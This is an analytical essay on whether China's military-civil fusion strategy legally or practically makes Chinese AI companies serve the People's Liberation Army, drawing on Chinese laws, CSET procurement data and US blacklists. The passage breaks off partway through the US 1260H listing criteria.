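# The claim that military-civil fusion makes every Chinese AI lab an arm of the People's Liberation Army

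## What is military-civil fusion, and what do US officials say it does to Chinese AI companies?

Military-civil fusion (MCF) is the Chinese state's strategy of joining its civilian and defence economies. Chinese leaders want private companies, universities and investors to contribute to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and they want military research to feed back into the civilian economy. The PLA is the country's armed forces and answers to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission. The strategy covers weapons, but also infrastructure, logistics, data and preparations for wartime mobilisation. AI is prominent in it. According to the U.S. State Department's 2020 explainer *What is Military-Civil Fusion (MCF)?*, the Party expects AI to drive the next revolution in warfare and wants China to be the first to make that change.

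Some US officials and legislators have concluded that every Chinese AI company is in effect an arm of the PLA. They have used that conclusion to argue for blacklists, investment bans and limits on research ties.

### The claim in Washington

The claim took its strongest form during Donald Trump's first term. In a lecture on China in Washington in October 2019, Vice President Mike Pence said that "by law and presidential fiat", private, state-owned and foreign companies in China all had to share their technologies with the military (Pence, 2019, *US-China Affairs*). Secretary of State Mike Pompeo repeated the point to Silicon Valley executives in January 2020, saying that Chinese companies and researchers must, "under penalty of law, share technology with the Chinese military", according to the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald.

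The investor Peter Thiel had made the claim before either of them, in an article attacking Google for opening an AI lab in Beijing while ending an AI contract with the Pentagon. Thiel (2019), in *Good for Google, Bad for America*, wrote that Xi Jinping had added civil-military fusion to the Communist Party's constitution, and that it "mandates that all research done in China be shared" with the PLA. The Party's constitution is a different document from China's national one, and it only names MCF in a list of strategies for members to carry out. Fox Business' *Peter Thiel*, a news report on the article, missed this distinction and said that China had passed a law.

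Other officials talked more about Beijing's power over companies than about its laws. Patrick Shanahan, then acting defence secretary, told the Senate that Beijing's ownership of some companies and influence over the rest gave Beijing a "direct pipeline" to civilian technology, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Pentagon Warns Silicon Valley About Aiding Chinese Military*. Christopher Ford, an assistant secretary of state who spent a year warning allies and companies about MCF, called China's technology giants "tools of the Chinese Communist Party" in a speech that IPVM's *US State Department* (2019) covered. Ford (2020) later wrote that MCF had national law and state coercion behind it and left nobody within Beijing's reach "any choice but to comply".

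The U.S. State Department's *The PRC's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2020), the transcript of a March 2020 press briefing, shows how easily these claims are confused with one another. An unnamed senior official first said that Chinese partners in joint ventures had to share useful technologies with the PLA or face legal penalties. A reporter then asked whether Huawei, the telecoms company, was a branch of the PLA. The official knew of no commander or platoon inside Huawei, but said that two Chinese laws would compel the company to cooperate if the security services asked. This is a much weaker claim, because a company that has to answer a request may never receive one, and the official was referring to the security and intelligence services, not the army.

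The claim now rests less on law and more on the records of particular companies. In December 2025, nine Republican chairs of congressional committees and subcommittees asked the Pentagon to add companies to its 1260H list, the yearly public list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States (Moolenaar, Scott and colleagues, 2025). They described the companies as military-civil fusion contributors "central to PLA modernization". Under large AI models they named only DeepSeek, relying largely on a State Department official's remarks to Reuters about DeepSeek's support for military and intelligence work.

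Their evidence on the other companies is uneven. The evidence against Unitree is direct, since one of its robot dogs carried a rifle in a PLA exercise. Against GenScript, a biotechnology company, they cited among other things its internal Party committee, which they considered consistent with MCF. Most large private companies in China have a Party committee, so the same reasoning would apply to most of them.

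The Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to the list in June 2026. In *Updated Pentagon List Targets China's Military-Civil Fusion Program* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute that wants tougher measures to follow, took the longer list as a sign of Beijing's growing commitment to MCF. The list is weak evidence of that commitment because US officials drew it up. The Chinese planning documents that FDD also cites are better evidence, and they too suggest that the commitment is growing.

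These statements contain three separate claims:

- Every Chinese company must serve the PLA, as a standing legal duty. Pence and Pompeo said this.
- The state can make any Chinese company serve the PLA when it chooses. Ford said this, and the official at the briefing fell back on a version of it.
- Many Chinese companies already serve the PLA, whatever their reasons. Moolenaar and colleagues try to show this company by company.

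The difference matters because the two claims need different evidence and support different policies. If a legal duty exists, an American chipmaker or university doesn't need to ask what a particular Chinese partner does. But if it is only true that many companies work for the PLA, somebody has to find out which ones. The second claim could also be true without the first, since a country with no such duty could still have plenty of willing suppliers.

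### From Deng's factories to Xi's commission

MCF is the latest name for an old aim. Deng Xiaoping called for "civil-military integration" from 1978 onwards. At first, he wanted to use military resources to rebuild the civilian economy, which Mao's policies had wrecked, as the analyst Elsa Kania recounts in The Strategy Bridge's *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States*. As the country grew richer, its leaders became more interested in having civilian companies take on military work. They had also studied the fall of the Soviet Union and blamed it partly on excessive military spending. An army that could draw on a growing commercial economy would cost less than one with a separate industry.

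The Party began using the phrase "military-civil fusion" under Hu Jintao in 2007, and in 2012 Hu was still urging a Chinese path to integrating the military and civilian sectors. Xi Jinping made it the standard term and raised it to a national strategy, in 2014 according to Ford and in 2015 according to Kania. Official English translations often translate the old and new phrases the same way, which hides the change. In January 2017 the Party set up a Central Commission for the Development of Military-Civil Fusion, headed by Xi, to coordinate ministries, provinces and the PLA.

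Provinces and some cities copied the arrangement. In *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, Kania (2023) told a US congressional commission that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which regulates the technology industry, had opened a department to promote MCF. Kania could not tell how well all these bodies worked together. A formal strategy outline followed in 2018, but the Party has never released the full text.

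### What the strategy consists of

In an early procurement reform, the PLA's equipment department began publishing notices on a website in 2015 so that companies outside the arms industry could see what the PLA wanted to buy. In 2017 the Central Military Commission's science and technology arm set up a "rapid response" group, first in Shenzhen, to turn commercial technology into military projects on short deadlines. The PLA also runs contests. Since 2016 its ground forces have held one for unmanned vehicles, which is open to private companies and research institutes as well as the state-owned arms makers.

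*Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a study by Kania and Lorand Laskai for the think tank CNAS, counted more than 35 investment funds launched since 2015 for companies connected with MCF, with planned capital of over $68.5 billion. The funds may have raised less than that, because state investment vehicles in China usually have to raise about two-thirds of their capital from outside government, and officials tend to announce the target before they have the cash. Some of the money may also return to the state-owned arms industry.

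Shared laboratories involve AI companies in military work more directly. Baidu and CETC, a large state-owned maker of military electronics, set up a joint laboratory to apply AI, big data and cloud computing to military command and control. Tianjin's local government founded an AI centre for military-civil fusion that works with the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research institution.

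University ties are older and more widespread. Seven universities known as the "Seven Sons of National Defence" have supported the PLA for decades. According to CNAS, several hundred Chinese universities take military funding, teach military students or do defence research. Tsinghua, one of the country's best universities, has had the Central Military Commission's support for research on cooperation between humans and machines in military operations.

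Nearly all of this relies on incentives. That is some evidence against the idea of a standing legal duty, since a state that could already demand every company's technology would have less need to attract it with contests and investment funds. But the evidence is weak, because governments with sweeping emergency powers also pay their suppliers.

Military-civil fusion (MCF) takes much of its design from the United States. Chinese military writers use the same term for the Pentagon's relations with US industry, and believe the United States has gone furthest with it. Chinese reports have called the Shenzhen group "China's DIUx", after the Pentagon's outpost in Silicon Valley. Ford insisted that MCF was nothing like what normal countries do. Kania stresses the parallels, but largely agrees with Ford that a Chinese company would find it very hard to refuse the military outright, as an American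 company can.

### A remedy for a closed arms industry

Many analysts read MCF as a response to weakness. For decades, a handful of state-owned conglomerates with state-protected monopolies have supplied most of the PLA's equipment. CNAS describes them as rigid and largely cut off from the commercial companies that produce most of China's new technology. Some senior officers kept buying from them because of graft and familiarity, even where private companies may have had better products.

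A company from outside the defence industry needed licences and secrecy clearances to do military work. The licences alone could take years and cost as much as a million yuan, about $141,000. Companies with foreign investors could not get them, a serious obstacle for technology companies that had raised money abroad. Qihoo 360, a cybersecurity company, gave up its US stock listing and relisted in China, apparently to prove its loyalty. On this reading, Xi's repeated calls for fusion suggest that leaders are frustrated at not having achieved it.

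The argument is reasonable, but it describes where MCF started. It also fits AI less well than ships or aircraft, because a conglomerate with a protected monopoly on airframes has no similar control over language models. By 2023 Kania was still sceptical that China would achieve seamless integration, but judged that the scale of MCF would probably exceed comparable American efforts and saw more progress in emerging industries than in traditional weapons.

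The term "military-civil fusion" (MCF) has become rarer in official Chinese texts. China's five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 promised to deepen "military-civil" collaboration in science and technology, including AI. The next plan, in March 2026, referred to "national strategic integration" between the country's military and its industry, according to FDD. Xi has for years described the goal as an integrated national strategic system. US sanctions probably contributed to the change, since a company that advertised its part in MCF gave Washington a reason to blacklist it. Kania also noted that the Party was tightening its control of information. Anyone who tries to measure MCF by searching recent documents for the phrase will therefore miss activity that continues under other names.

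### What a US listing does to a company

Washington has three main instruments against companies that it links to the PLA, and they differ a great deal in force.

The Commerce Department's Entity List is the harshest US blacklist for a company that depends on American technology. Exporters need a licence to send a listed organisation US goods, software or know-how, and the department often refuses. For an AI company, losing access to advanced chips matters most.

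The investment ban applies to companies on a separate Treasury list, which covers what the US government calls China's military-industrial complex. Americans may not buy or sell these companies' publicly traded shares and bonds, but the companies can still do business with American customers and suppliers.

The 1260H list, named after a section of a 2021 defence act, has a narrower legal effect than the other two. It directly restricts only the Pentagon's own buying. Since June 2026 the department may not sign contracts with listed companies, and from June 2027 it may not buy their products through other suppliers either. The list does not block exports or share purchases. It is also the easiest of the three to misread, because a "Chinese military company" need not belong to the PLA. The law lets the Pentagon list companies that the army neither owns nor controls as "military-civil fusion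 contributors".

The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies had 188 names in June 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies*. It includes three of China's AI champions, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent (The Straits Times, *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD of aiding China's military*, 2026). The Pentagon published a similar version in February but withdrew it without explanation (Space War, *Pentagon says Alibaba, Baidu and other tech firms aiding China's military*). FDD connects the withdrawal with Trump's visit to Beijing in May, so diplomacy seems to have affected the timing. Alibaba and Baidu strongly reject the label, according to Liu (2026) in *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms*, and Chinese technology companies fear damage to their reputations and the tougher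 sanctions that could follow.

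## Does Chinese law oblige AI companies to work for the army?

None of the Chinese laws that US officials and commentators usually cite requires companies to share their technology with the PLA. But several impose broad duties to help with defence or security, some of which cover requests from military bodies. The state's strongest powers are in a separate mobilisation law, which China revised in August 2026.

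### The Party's constitution and the security laws

The Party constitution that Thiel cited binds Party members, not companies. A company founder who belongs to the Party must, as a member, support MCF, but the 2017 amendment doesn't specify what that involves. It lists MCF last of seven strategies, after others such as revitalising the countryside. CNAS found no duty to share research with the army in the national constitution either.

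Article 11 of the National Security Law of 2015 gives every citizen, company and organisation a duty to safeguard national security. Article 77 requires people and organisations to help with national security work and give necessary support to the security services, the police and the relevant military bodies. The law has no clause on handing over technology, but the Party defines security to include economic, scientific and technological security, so officials could interpret the duty very broadly. CNAS accepts that they could extend it to defence technology, but doubts that such vague clauses would be an effective way of getting it.

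The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work. It covers military as well as civilian intelligence bodies, so the PLA can invoke it, but only for intelligence work. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators, which include nearly any company with an online service, to give technical support to the police and the state security organs, but not to the army.

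Two new articles in China's Cybersecurity Law, in effect since January 2026, create no duty to the PLA. One puts cybersecurity work under the Party's leadership, according to Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*. The other commits the state to supporting AI development, according to CADE Project's *China updates Cybersecurity Law to reinforce AI innovation and regulatory oversight*.

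US officials have sometimes conflated military-civil fusion with companies' duty to assist the intelligence services. When the Commerce Department announced a ban on TikTok in 2020, it said that TikTok was "an active participant in civil-military fusion" and had to cooperate with the Party's intelligence services. But the ban was based on data collection and privacy, as the analyst Emily Weinstein pointed out in a 2021 ChinaFile exchange with Kania and Cheung.

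### The National Defense Law

The National Defense Law is a more plausible source of a standing duty to the army. The CNAS study quoted the 1997 text, but a new version had taken effect on 1 January 2021, a few weeks before the study came out. Legislators had revised 54 articles, added six and deleted three, according to JURIST's *China amended national defense law takes effect* (2021).

The NPC Standing Committee's *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020) requires all enterprises to support and participate in national defence development "in accordance with the law", and to fulfil their defence duties (Article 7). Anyone who refuses those duties "shall be held legally responsible" (Article 11). The phrase "in accordance with the law" limits the obligation considerably, because what a particular company has to do depends on other provisions.

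Article 56 is more direct. It requires citizens and organisations to provide "convenience or other assistance" to the armed forces for training, readiness duties and operations, even without a declaration of war or mobilisation. An officer who wanted help from an AI company could cite it. Its wording on investment is much weaker, since the state only "encourages and supports" companies that invest in defence.

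Article 35 is the closest match for Pence's claim that companies must share their technologies, but it requires the state, rather than companies, to promote the sharing of scientific and technological resources. Companies that take military orders must keep secrets, deliver on time and meet quality standards. In return, the NPC Standing Committee's text provides for preferential policies for them. These rules imply that a company has some choice about taking an order.

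### What changes when China mobilises

Companies have much less choice in a crisis. The National Defense Law allows the state to requisition property for mobilisation, with compensation for direct losses. The National Defense Mobilization Law sets out the details, and its first revision since 2010 took effect on 1 October 2026. The revised law's definition of mobilisation covers threats to China's "development interests" as well as to its sovereignty and territory (quoted in China Daily, *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities*, 2026). A new clause promotes the use of advanced technologies in mobilisation.

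Under the draft revision of the National Defence Mobilisation Law published in April (NPC Standing Committee, *中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)*, 2026), the Standing Committee decides on mobilisation, but the government and the Central Military Commission can act first if a threat is direct and immediate. Once mobilisation begins, nobody may refuse a lawful requisition of facilities, equipment, premises or other goods. This plainly covers data centres, but it is less clear that it covers trained AI models.

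Some duties also apply in peacetime. Companies with assigned tasks in military research or production must stockpile the technology, data and software they would need. Telecoms and cybersecurity companies, among others, must set up and train support teams. The draft also allows fines for companies that refuse or deliberately delay military procurement, which is the closest these texts come to a duty to sell to the army. That clause is not expressly limited to the period after a mobilisation order, but it is part of a mobilisation law, and how far it applies in peacetime is uncertain.

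The strongest recent case that all this amounts to a permanent obligation is Samantha Hoffman's *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization*. Hoffman's example is Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese AI company Moonshot released in July 2026. Hoffman argues that the law treats the model as a "mobilizable asset", whatever its origins. Hoffman also argues that the requirement for critical technology to have military uses is permanent, because companies must prepare in peacetime.

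The first half of this is persuasive about wartime, but the second half goes further than the draft. The draft requires only companies with military tasks to stockpile, and only companies in listed sectors to have support teams. AI development is not one of those sectors, nor is it on the list in Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026), which describes the adopted version. A large company with a cloud or cybersecurity business might still be covered.

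Datenna, which sells background checks on Chinese companies, reads the adopted law even more broadly. It believes a new article on data services lets the state take any data closely related to mobilisation from any Chinese entity, which would leave no meaningful legal barrier between companies' data and the military. In the April draft, the article on data services was a single sentence that committed the state to building a data system for mobilisation and did not mention companies.

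### The law on military-civil fusion that never came

China has been considering a law on MCF itself since at least March 2012, when it reached the legislative agenda. A draft existed by autumn 2018 but made little progress over the next two years. China still had no such law in July 2023, when Kania discussed the subject on The China Project's podcast *The myths and realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion program*.

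A military-civil fusion law does not seem to be coming soon. The legislature's plan for the five years to 2028 contains 130 projects, and none is such a law, according to the full translation by NPC Observer, a website that follows Chinese legislation. The plan for 2026, the NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), does not include one either.

The annual plan is weak evidence on its own, because it also omits the mobilisation law, which legislators passed in August. Both plans allow for unlisted defence bills. The five-year plan is more informative, because it did list the mobilisation law. Some of what an MCF law might have contained may have ended up in that law. Datenna thinks its revision turned several MCF principles from scattered policies into statute.

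CNAS treats the long delay in passing an MCF law as evidence that Beijing does not already have the legal powers it needs. Chinese experts complain that MCF lacks legal standing, and that rules the PLA issues locally do not bind people outside its authority. Some of the difficulty concerns intellectual property and how to transfer technology between military and commercial organisations. These problems arise when people are trying to cooperate, so the missing law shows that the rules for routine collaboration were poor, but it shows much less about whether the state could force a particular company to hand something over.

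### Can a company say no?

CNAS concedes that if the army or the government badly wants a technology, it can get it through pressure outside the law. A Chinese company has little recourse, whereas an American one can go to court or to the press, as Apple did when the FBI wanted it to unlock an iPhone. Kania and Laskai argue that Beijing seldom works this way, because coercion is a poor way to build an industry. A modern weapon has tens of thousands of components from thousands of suppliers, and nobody can order that many companies to collaborate inventively. Central and local policies have therefore concentrated on making military work attractive.

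They also give examples of companies resisting officials. When the internet regulator asked the ride-hailing company Didi for user data, Didi hesitated, then printed the data out on paper, which made it much harder to use. Tencent and Alibaba initially refused to give the central bank customer data for a credit-scoring programme. Technology companies are also often slow to carry out censorship orders.

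These cases are good evidence that large companies don't automatically obey. But none involves a military request, so they reveal little about how companies would respond to the army. A company might stall a regulator over commercially valuable data but not dare to stall the PLA. Printing out the data was also a form of compliance, though an unhelpful one, and Tencent and Alibaba's refusal was only initial. The examples also date from 2020 or earlier. By 2023 Kania was describing greater Party intrusion into technology companies over the previous couple of years, so the same behaviour might now be riskier.

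The Party has several ways to pressure companies without a legal order. It has expanded its committees inside technology companies and made favourable financing depend on serving its goals. But CNAS, citing research by Lauren Yu-Hsin Lin and Curtis Milhaupt, reports that even state-owned enterprises don't always follow Party orders and that compliance is often symbolic. Among private companies, the best predictor of compliance was whether the board or chief executive had political connections. A Party committee alone is therefore weak evidence that a company works for the army.

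Analysts who are more worried about military-civil fusion would say that what companies do in practice matters more than the written law. An early 2021 article in Foreign Policy, also featured on the website of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned against underestimating the strategy. It quoted a former senior CIA official who said that China's Ministry of State Security did not control Tencent, but that whenever the security services needed assistance, companies like Tencent were "providing it". The remark is second-hand and again concerns the security services, not the army. Still, it describes a plausible arrangement, in which a company runs its own affairs most of the time and helps when asked.

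There is a stronger case for this view than the one the CIA official made. Vague duties help the state, because a company can't tell where they end and an official can always find one to cite. A company that refuses has no independent court to protect it, and it still needs licences, loans and official goodwill for the rest of its business. Most executives would give in long before anyone issued an order, so outsiders would rarely see any coercion even if the threat of it was a major reason companies complied. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that companies are free to refuse, and the line CNAS draws between incentives and coercion is less clear than it looks.

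This argument supports the claim that the state *can* compel companies, but it doesn't establish that it routinely does. If fear of refusing were enough to bring companies into military work, it would be hard to explain why so few private technology companies had taken any on by 2019, or why licensing rules exclude companies with foreign investors. Kania's 2023 position seems about right: the "sticks are sizable", but forced transfers are not a regular or sustainable mechanism, and incentives and partnerships matter more in the system's day-to-day working.

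In the ChinaFile exchange, Kania and Laskai suggested offering better access to global markets to Chinese companies that stayed out of MCF. That policy only makes sense if companies have some choice. Two years later, Kania thought the opportunity had largely passed, because companies with global ambitions now had less reason to keep their distance from the PLA.

A trained AI model is easier to seize than the supply chain of a fighter jet, because the model is a set of files and a single order could produce a copy. The PLA doesn't need an order to get open-weight models, whose developers publish those files for anyone to run. The PLA can't so easily get the continuing work of engineers who adapt a model to military data, run it on secure networks and fix it when it fails. It usually has to commission that work, and some of the notices and contracts are public.

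## How much of the army's AI comes from private companies and civilian universities?

Private companies win many of the PLA's published AI contracts, but state-owned arms makers win the larger ones. Most Chinese AI companies do not appear among the winners.

### Few private suppliers before 2020

Chinese experts estimated that less than 1% of the country's private high-tech companies did defence-related work in 2010. By 2019 the estimate had risen only to about 2%, and CNAS reports that these companies mostly had auxiliary roles. Both estimates are rough and cover all high technology, not only AI. In 2016 around 1,000 private companies held the certificate for developing or producing advanced weapons. The total number of private suppliers was higher because many military goods don't require the certificate.

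Licensing and secrecy rules kept many companies out of military work, and the ban on foreign investors also covered money from Hong Kong and Macau. Chinese analysts came to see purely domestic funding as a requirement for sensitive contracts. Many companies also had little reason to seek military work, since commercial work often paid better. CNAS contrasted this with the United States, where Amazon and Microsoft were competing fiercely for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract.

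### CSET's count of AI contracts

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a CSET study by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), draws on 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from January 2023 to December 2024. The buyer was the PLA in most cases and a state-owned arms maker in some others. Of the 3,789 organisations that bid, 1,560 won at least one contract.

The researchers then used websites and business registrations to sort the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts into three groups. They credited a subsidiary's contracts to its parent. They use "nontraditional vendor" to mean a company that does not report state ownership.

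| Repeat winners | Organisations | Contracts | Disclosed value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |

(The contract count for state-owned enterprises is an estimate, worked out from their average contract and the share of their contracts without a published price.)

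Nontraditional vendors made up 72% of the repeat winners and won more contracts than either of the other groups. But they received only about 26% of the disclosed money, while state-owned enterprises received 63%. Eleven of the fifteen organisations with the most contracts were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties. CETC won 90 contracts. The only nontraditional vendor to win at least 20 was iFlytek Digital, which has close ties to the speech-recognition company iFlytek.

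Most of the nontraditional vendors are small, and 208 of the 243 have less than $10 million in registered capital (the money that shareholders have committed to invest). Those that McFaul and colleagues describe mostly make drones, simulators or data-analysis software. Chengdu JOUAV won 12 contracts, mainly for drones. PIESAT, which works with satellite data, won a $222,111 contract for a drone training simulator. Few of these companies appear to be AI labs in the sense of developing large models.

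The sums are also small by military standards. The notices that give a price add up to $535.5 million over two years, while China's military spends several hundred billion dollars a year.

### Gaps in the data

The study covers only published notices, so it almost certainly underestimates how much AI the PLA buys. It is hard to say how secret contracts would change the balance between state-owned and private suppliers. State-owned conglomerates are still protected from competition in major weapons programmes, but a company that does well in public tenders can gain access to invitation-only contracts, which may be one reason so many companies bid for small public ones.

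About 27% of the notices give no price. A larger gap is that the researchers did not classify the 1,222 organisations that won only one contract. These organisations account for more than 40% of all the contracts and roughly $148 million of the disclosed money. Nontraditional vendors therefore received between 19% of all the disclosed money, if none of these organisations was a nontraditional vendor, and 47%, if all of them were.

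The definition of AI is broad, covering virtual reality, logistics systems, data collection and hardware that "may incorporate or enable" AI. Keywords as general as "data", "server" and "simulation" could mark a project title as AI-related if a language model agreed. If it disagreed, a person decided. A company can therefore count as an AI supplier because it sold the PLA drones.

A "nontraditional" vendor may not be fully private. Sichuan Tengden, a nontraditional vendor, won six contracts. A former deputy director of a state-owned aircraft design institute founded it in 2016, and two provincial-level governments later invested heavily in it. It sold the PLA Rocket Force a combat drone, one of the first known cases of a company outside the state-owned sector supplying a complete weapons system. McFaul and colleagues see Tengden as a model of what Beijing wants from MCF, but they accept that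 many of the vendors they class as nontraditional almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state.

### What share of AI companies supply the PLA?

The 72% figure is the share of the PLA's repeat AI suppliers that are nontraditional vendors. It does not show whether most private AI companies supply the PLA, because that also depends on how many such companies China has.

Official counts of China's AI companies vary, presumably because officials use different definitions. A Chinese government research academy put the number at over 5,100, according to China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025). The industry minister said it passed 6,200 in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026), but Beijing Municipal Government's *2026 Forbes China AI Tech Enterprise Top 50 Selection* (2026) gives over 4,800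 for the same year. The 5,100 figure is the most suitable here because it is the closest in time to CSET's contracts.

If all 243 nontraditional vendors count as AI companies, they make up just under 5% of China's total. The real share is probably lower, because many drone and simulator makers may not qualify.

A much more generous calculation counts all 1,222 one-time winners as private AI companies, which brings the total to 1,465, or 29% of China's AI companies. This is too high, because some of them must be universities or state-owned companies. Counting subsidiaries separately from their parents would raise the upper limit to about a third. Even then, at least two-thirds of China's AI companies won none of these contracts.

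This is strong evidence against the idea that every AI company is a known supplier to the PLA. It can't rule out hidden suppliers, because a company could have a classified contract, work as a subcontractor or sell through a reseller without appearing in any of these notices. The 5% figure also doesn't show growth from the 2019 estimate of 2%, because the older estimate covered all private high-tech companies and all defence work.

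People who think the integration is underestimated could reasonably point to the number of bidders instead. There were 3,789, about three-quarters as many as the official count of AI companies. They include universities and state-owned companies, and may include many businesses outside AI. Still, far more organisations have bid for PLA contracts than have won them.

Counting companies also gives a tiny start-up the same weight as Alibaba. If the dozen or so labs with China's best models all worked for the PLA, they would barely affect the percentage, but the claim about AI labs would be largely true. Finding out whether they do requires evidence about the individual companies.

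### Civilian universities

Research institutions won 423 contracts, almost half of which went to the Seven Sons of National Defence and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's main scientific research body. Civilian universities, which answer to the education ministry, local governments or other non-security agencies, won many of the others. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 and Tsinghua won seven.

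These contracts were for applied military work. Tsinghua won one for software that generates virtual targets for drones, which may help test how well the drones aim, and Beijing University of Technology won another for prototype hardware to help swarms of unmanned vehicles navigate together.

McFaul and colleagues checked the contract winners against a tracker from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that rates Chinese universities by the risk their defence links pose. Of the 51 universities with at least two contracts, the institute rated 29 as high or very high risk and 14 as medium or low risk. The other eight were not in the tracker. East China Normal University, which was rated low risk, won five contracts. A foreign university that checked its partners only against the tracker would not have found a high-risk rating for 22 of the 51.

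A university's civilian status is therefore a poor guide to whether it works for the PLA. But universities' work for the PLA is weak evidence about private companies, because China's leading universities are state institutions.

### What the PLA asks for

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) covers an earlier stage of procurement, using more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in the same two years. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for tools to find US naval vessels at sea and underwater, recognise people by their gait or generate deepfakes.

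None of the requests was for a major weapons system. Most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA described its needs in such detail to reach commercial vendors that had not worked with it before.

This fits the contract data well. The PLA seems to use open tenders for experiments and prototypes, which small companies can compete to supply, while still buying its main weapons from the state-owned conglomerates. The requests are weaker evidence than the contracts, though, because the PLA may not get what it asks for. The documents are also no longer online, and the study does not cite them individually, so other researchers can't easily check them.

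### Is the supplier base widening?

McFaul and colleagues say that private vendors and civilian universities now play a larger role in military AI, but that it is unclear whether military-civil fusion policies are the reason. Two-thirds of the nontraditional vendors were founded after 2010, and 73 of them from 2015 to 2017, when Xi was promoting military-civil fusion. China's technology industry was also growing very fast in those years, so many of these companies might have appeared without the policy.

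However, the study has no earlier period for comparison. AI-related awards rose by 20%, from 1,039 in May to December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. This shows that the PLA was publishing more AI contracts, but not that private companies were winning a larger share of them. Probasco and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as finding that the supplier base "has indeed diversified", a firmer conclusion than the study reached.

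The success rates have a similar problem. Nontraditional vendors won 61% of the contracts they bid for, and state-owned enterprises won 63%. McFaul and colleagues take this as a sign that state-owned enterprises face real competition, at least for these contracts. But both rates are too high, because each notice names at most three bidders and the comparison covers only organisations that won at least twice. That leaves out the many small companies that bid and never won.

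The policy analyst Charles Sun (2026) goes further in *The Private Firms Powering China’s Military AI Push*, an article in The Diplomat, and argues that private companies, most of them little known, now do most of the work of supplying the PLA with AI. Sun gives two reasons. First, US export controls have made private companies more dependent on Chinese chips and the state's goodwill, and military contracts are a visible way to show loyalty. Second, good AI models are now free to download, so the advantage goes to whoever can adapt one fastest, which favours small IT companies over state-owned giants.

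Sun's main example is 100 Trust, a company with 266 employees in the coal-mining province of Shanxi. It won some of the PLA's largest contracts for systems that use DeepSeek's models. In February 2026 the PLA banned it from military procurement for a year for submitting falsified bidding documents.

CSET's data do not support the claim that private companies do most of the army's AI work. Among repeat winners, private companies won the most contracts, but state-owned enterprises won more than twice as much money. The case of 100 Trust also suggests that winning a contract doesn't guarantee delivery of a working system. Sun acknowledges that the number of contracts is a poor measure of military capability, which weakens an argument that relies heavily on contract counts.

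The claim holds up better for one small part of the market. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found that private companies had won most of the PLA's contracts for tools built on DeepSeek's models. Sun describes their evidence as hundreds of DeepSeek tenders, but Cheung and Lau mention only dozens of documents over six months that explicitly called for DeepSeek, while the PLA's procurement platform posts around 25,000 notices a day. Reuters reported in the Taipei Times (2025) that it could not verify all the tenders.

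Sun is more persuasive in describing these suppliers as mostly obscure contractors that no US blacklist covers. If a small company is blacklisted, its owner can close it and register a new one with the same staff. McFaul and colleagues also found that the vast majority of nontraditional vendors were not under US sanctions. If this is right, a policy that focuses on China's famous AI companies will miss many of the businesses that hold PLA contracts.

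### Using a lab's model without the lab

The contractor that installs an AI model for the PLA is often not the lab that developed it. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick reviewed PLA requests for systems based on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and other companies. They believe commercial labs, rather than the government, develop China's most capable models, so the PLA benefits when those labs make progress.

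The PLA can get this benefit by hiring a vendor or by using an open-weight model itself. In May 2025, for example, a PLA research laboratory tried to buy sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which US export controls cover, to do research with models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. It did not need a contract with either company, because both had published their models.

McFaul and Bresnick say that public documents can't show how widely the PLA has adopted such systems. The documents do show that military use of a model is poor evidence of a relationship with its developer, since any other army could download the same files. Whether there is such a relationship matters a great deal to the claim that the lab is an arm of the PLA, though it may hardly matter to US officials who want to slow the PLA down, because the PLA gets a capable model either way.

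## What has the US government shown about particular AI companies, and what have the courts said?

The US government has published reasons for linking several Chinese AI companies to the state, but very little evidence that they work for the PLA. The best public evidence of military work comes from procurement records. Judges have faulted the Pentagon's reasoning or procedure in several cases, but have not decided whether any of the companies helps the PLA.

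### Who counts as a "Chinese military company"

The 1260H list covers only companies that operate in the United States, directly or indirectly, and that provide commercial services, manufacture or export. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Wuxi Apptec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a ruling on a biotechnology company's listing, such a company must also meet at least one of two conditions:

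- It has a close tie to certain state bodies. One of them owns or controls the company, or the company is affiliated with it or acts on its behalf. The bodies include the PLA, the police and the Ministry of State Security. They also include MIIT, SASAC (which holds the state's shares in state-owned enterprises) and SASTIND, an agency that coordinates weapons research.
- It is a "military-civil fusion contributor". A company can qualify through an affiliation with MIIT or the PLA, for example, or by knowingly receiving state help under military-industrial planning. A military production licence or an address in a military-civil fusion zone can also be enough.

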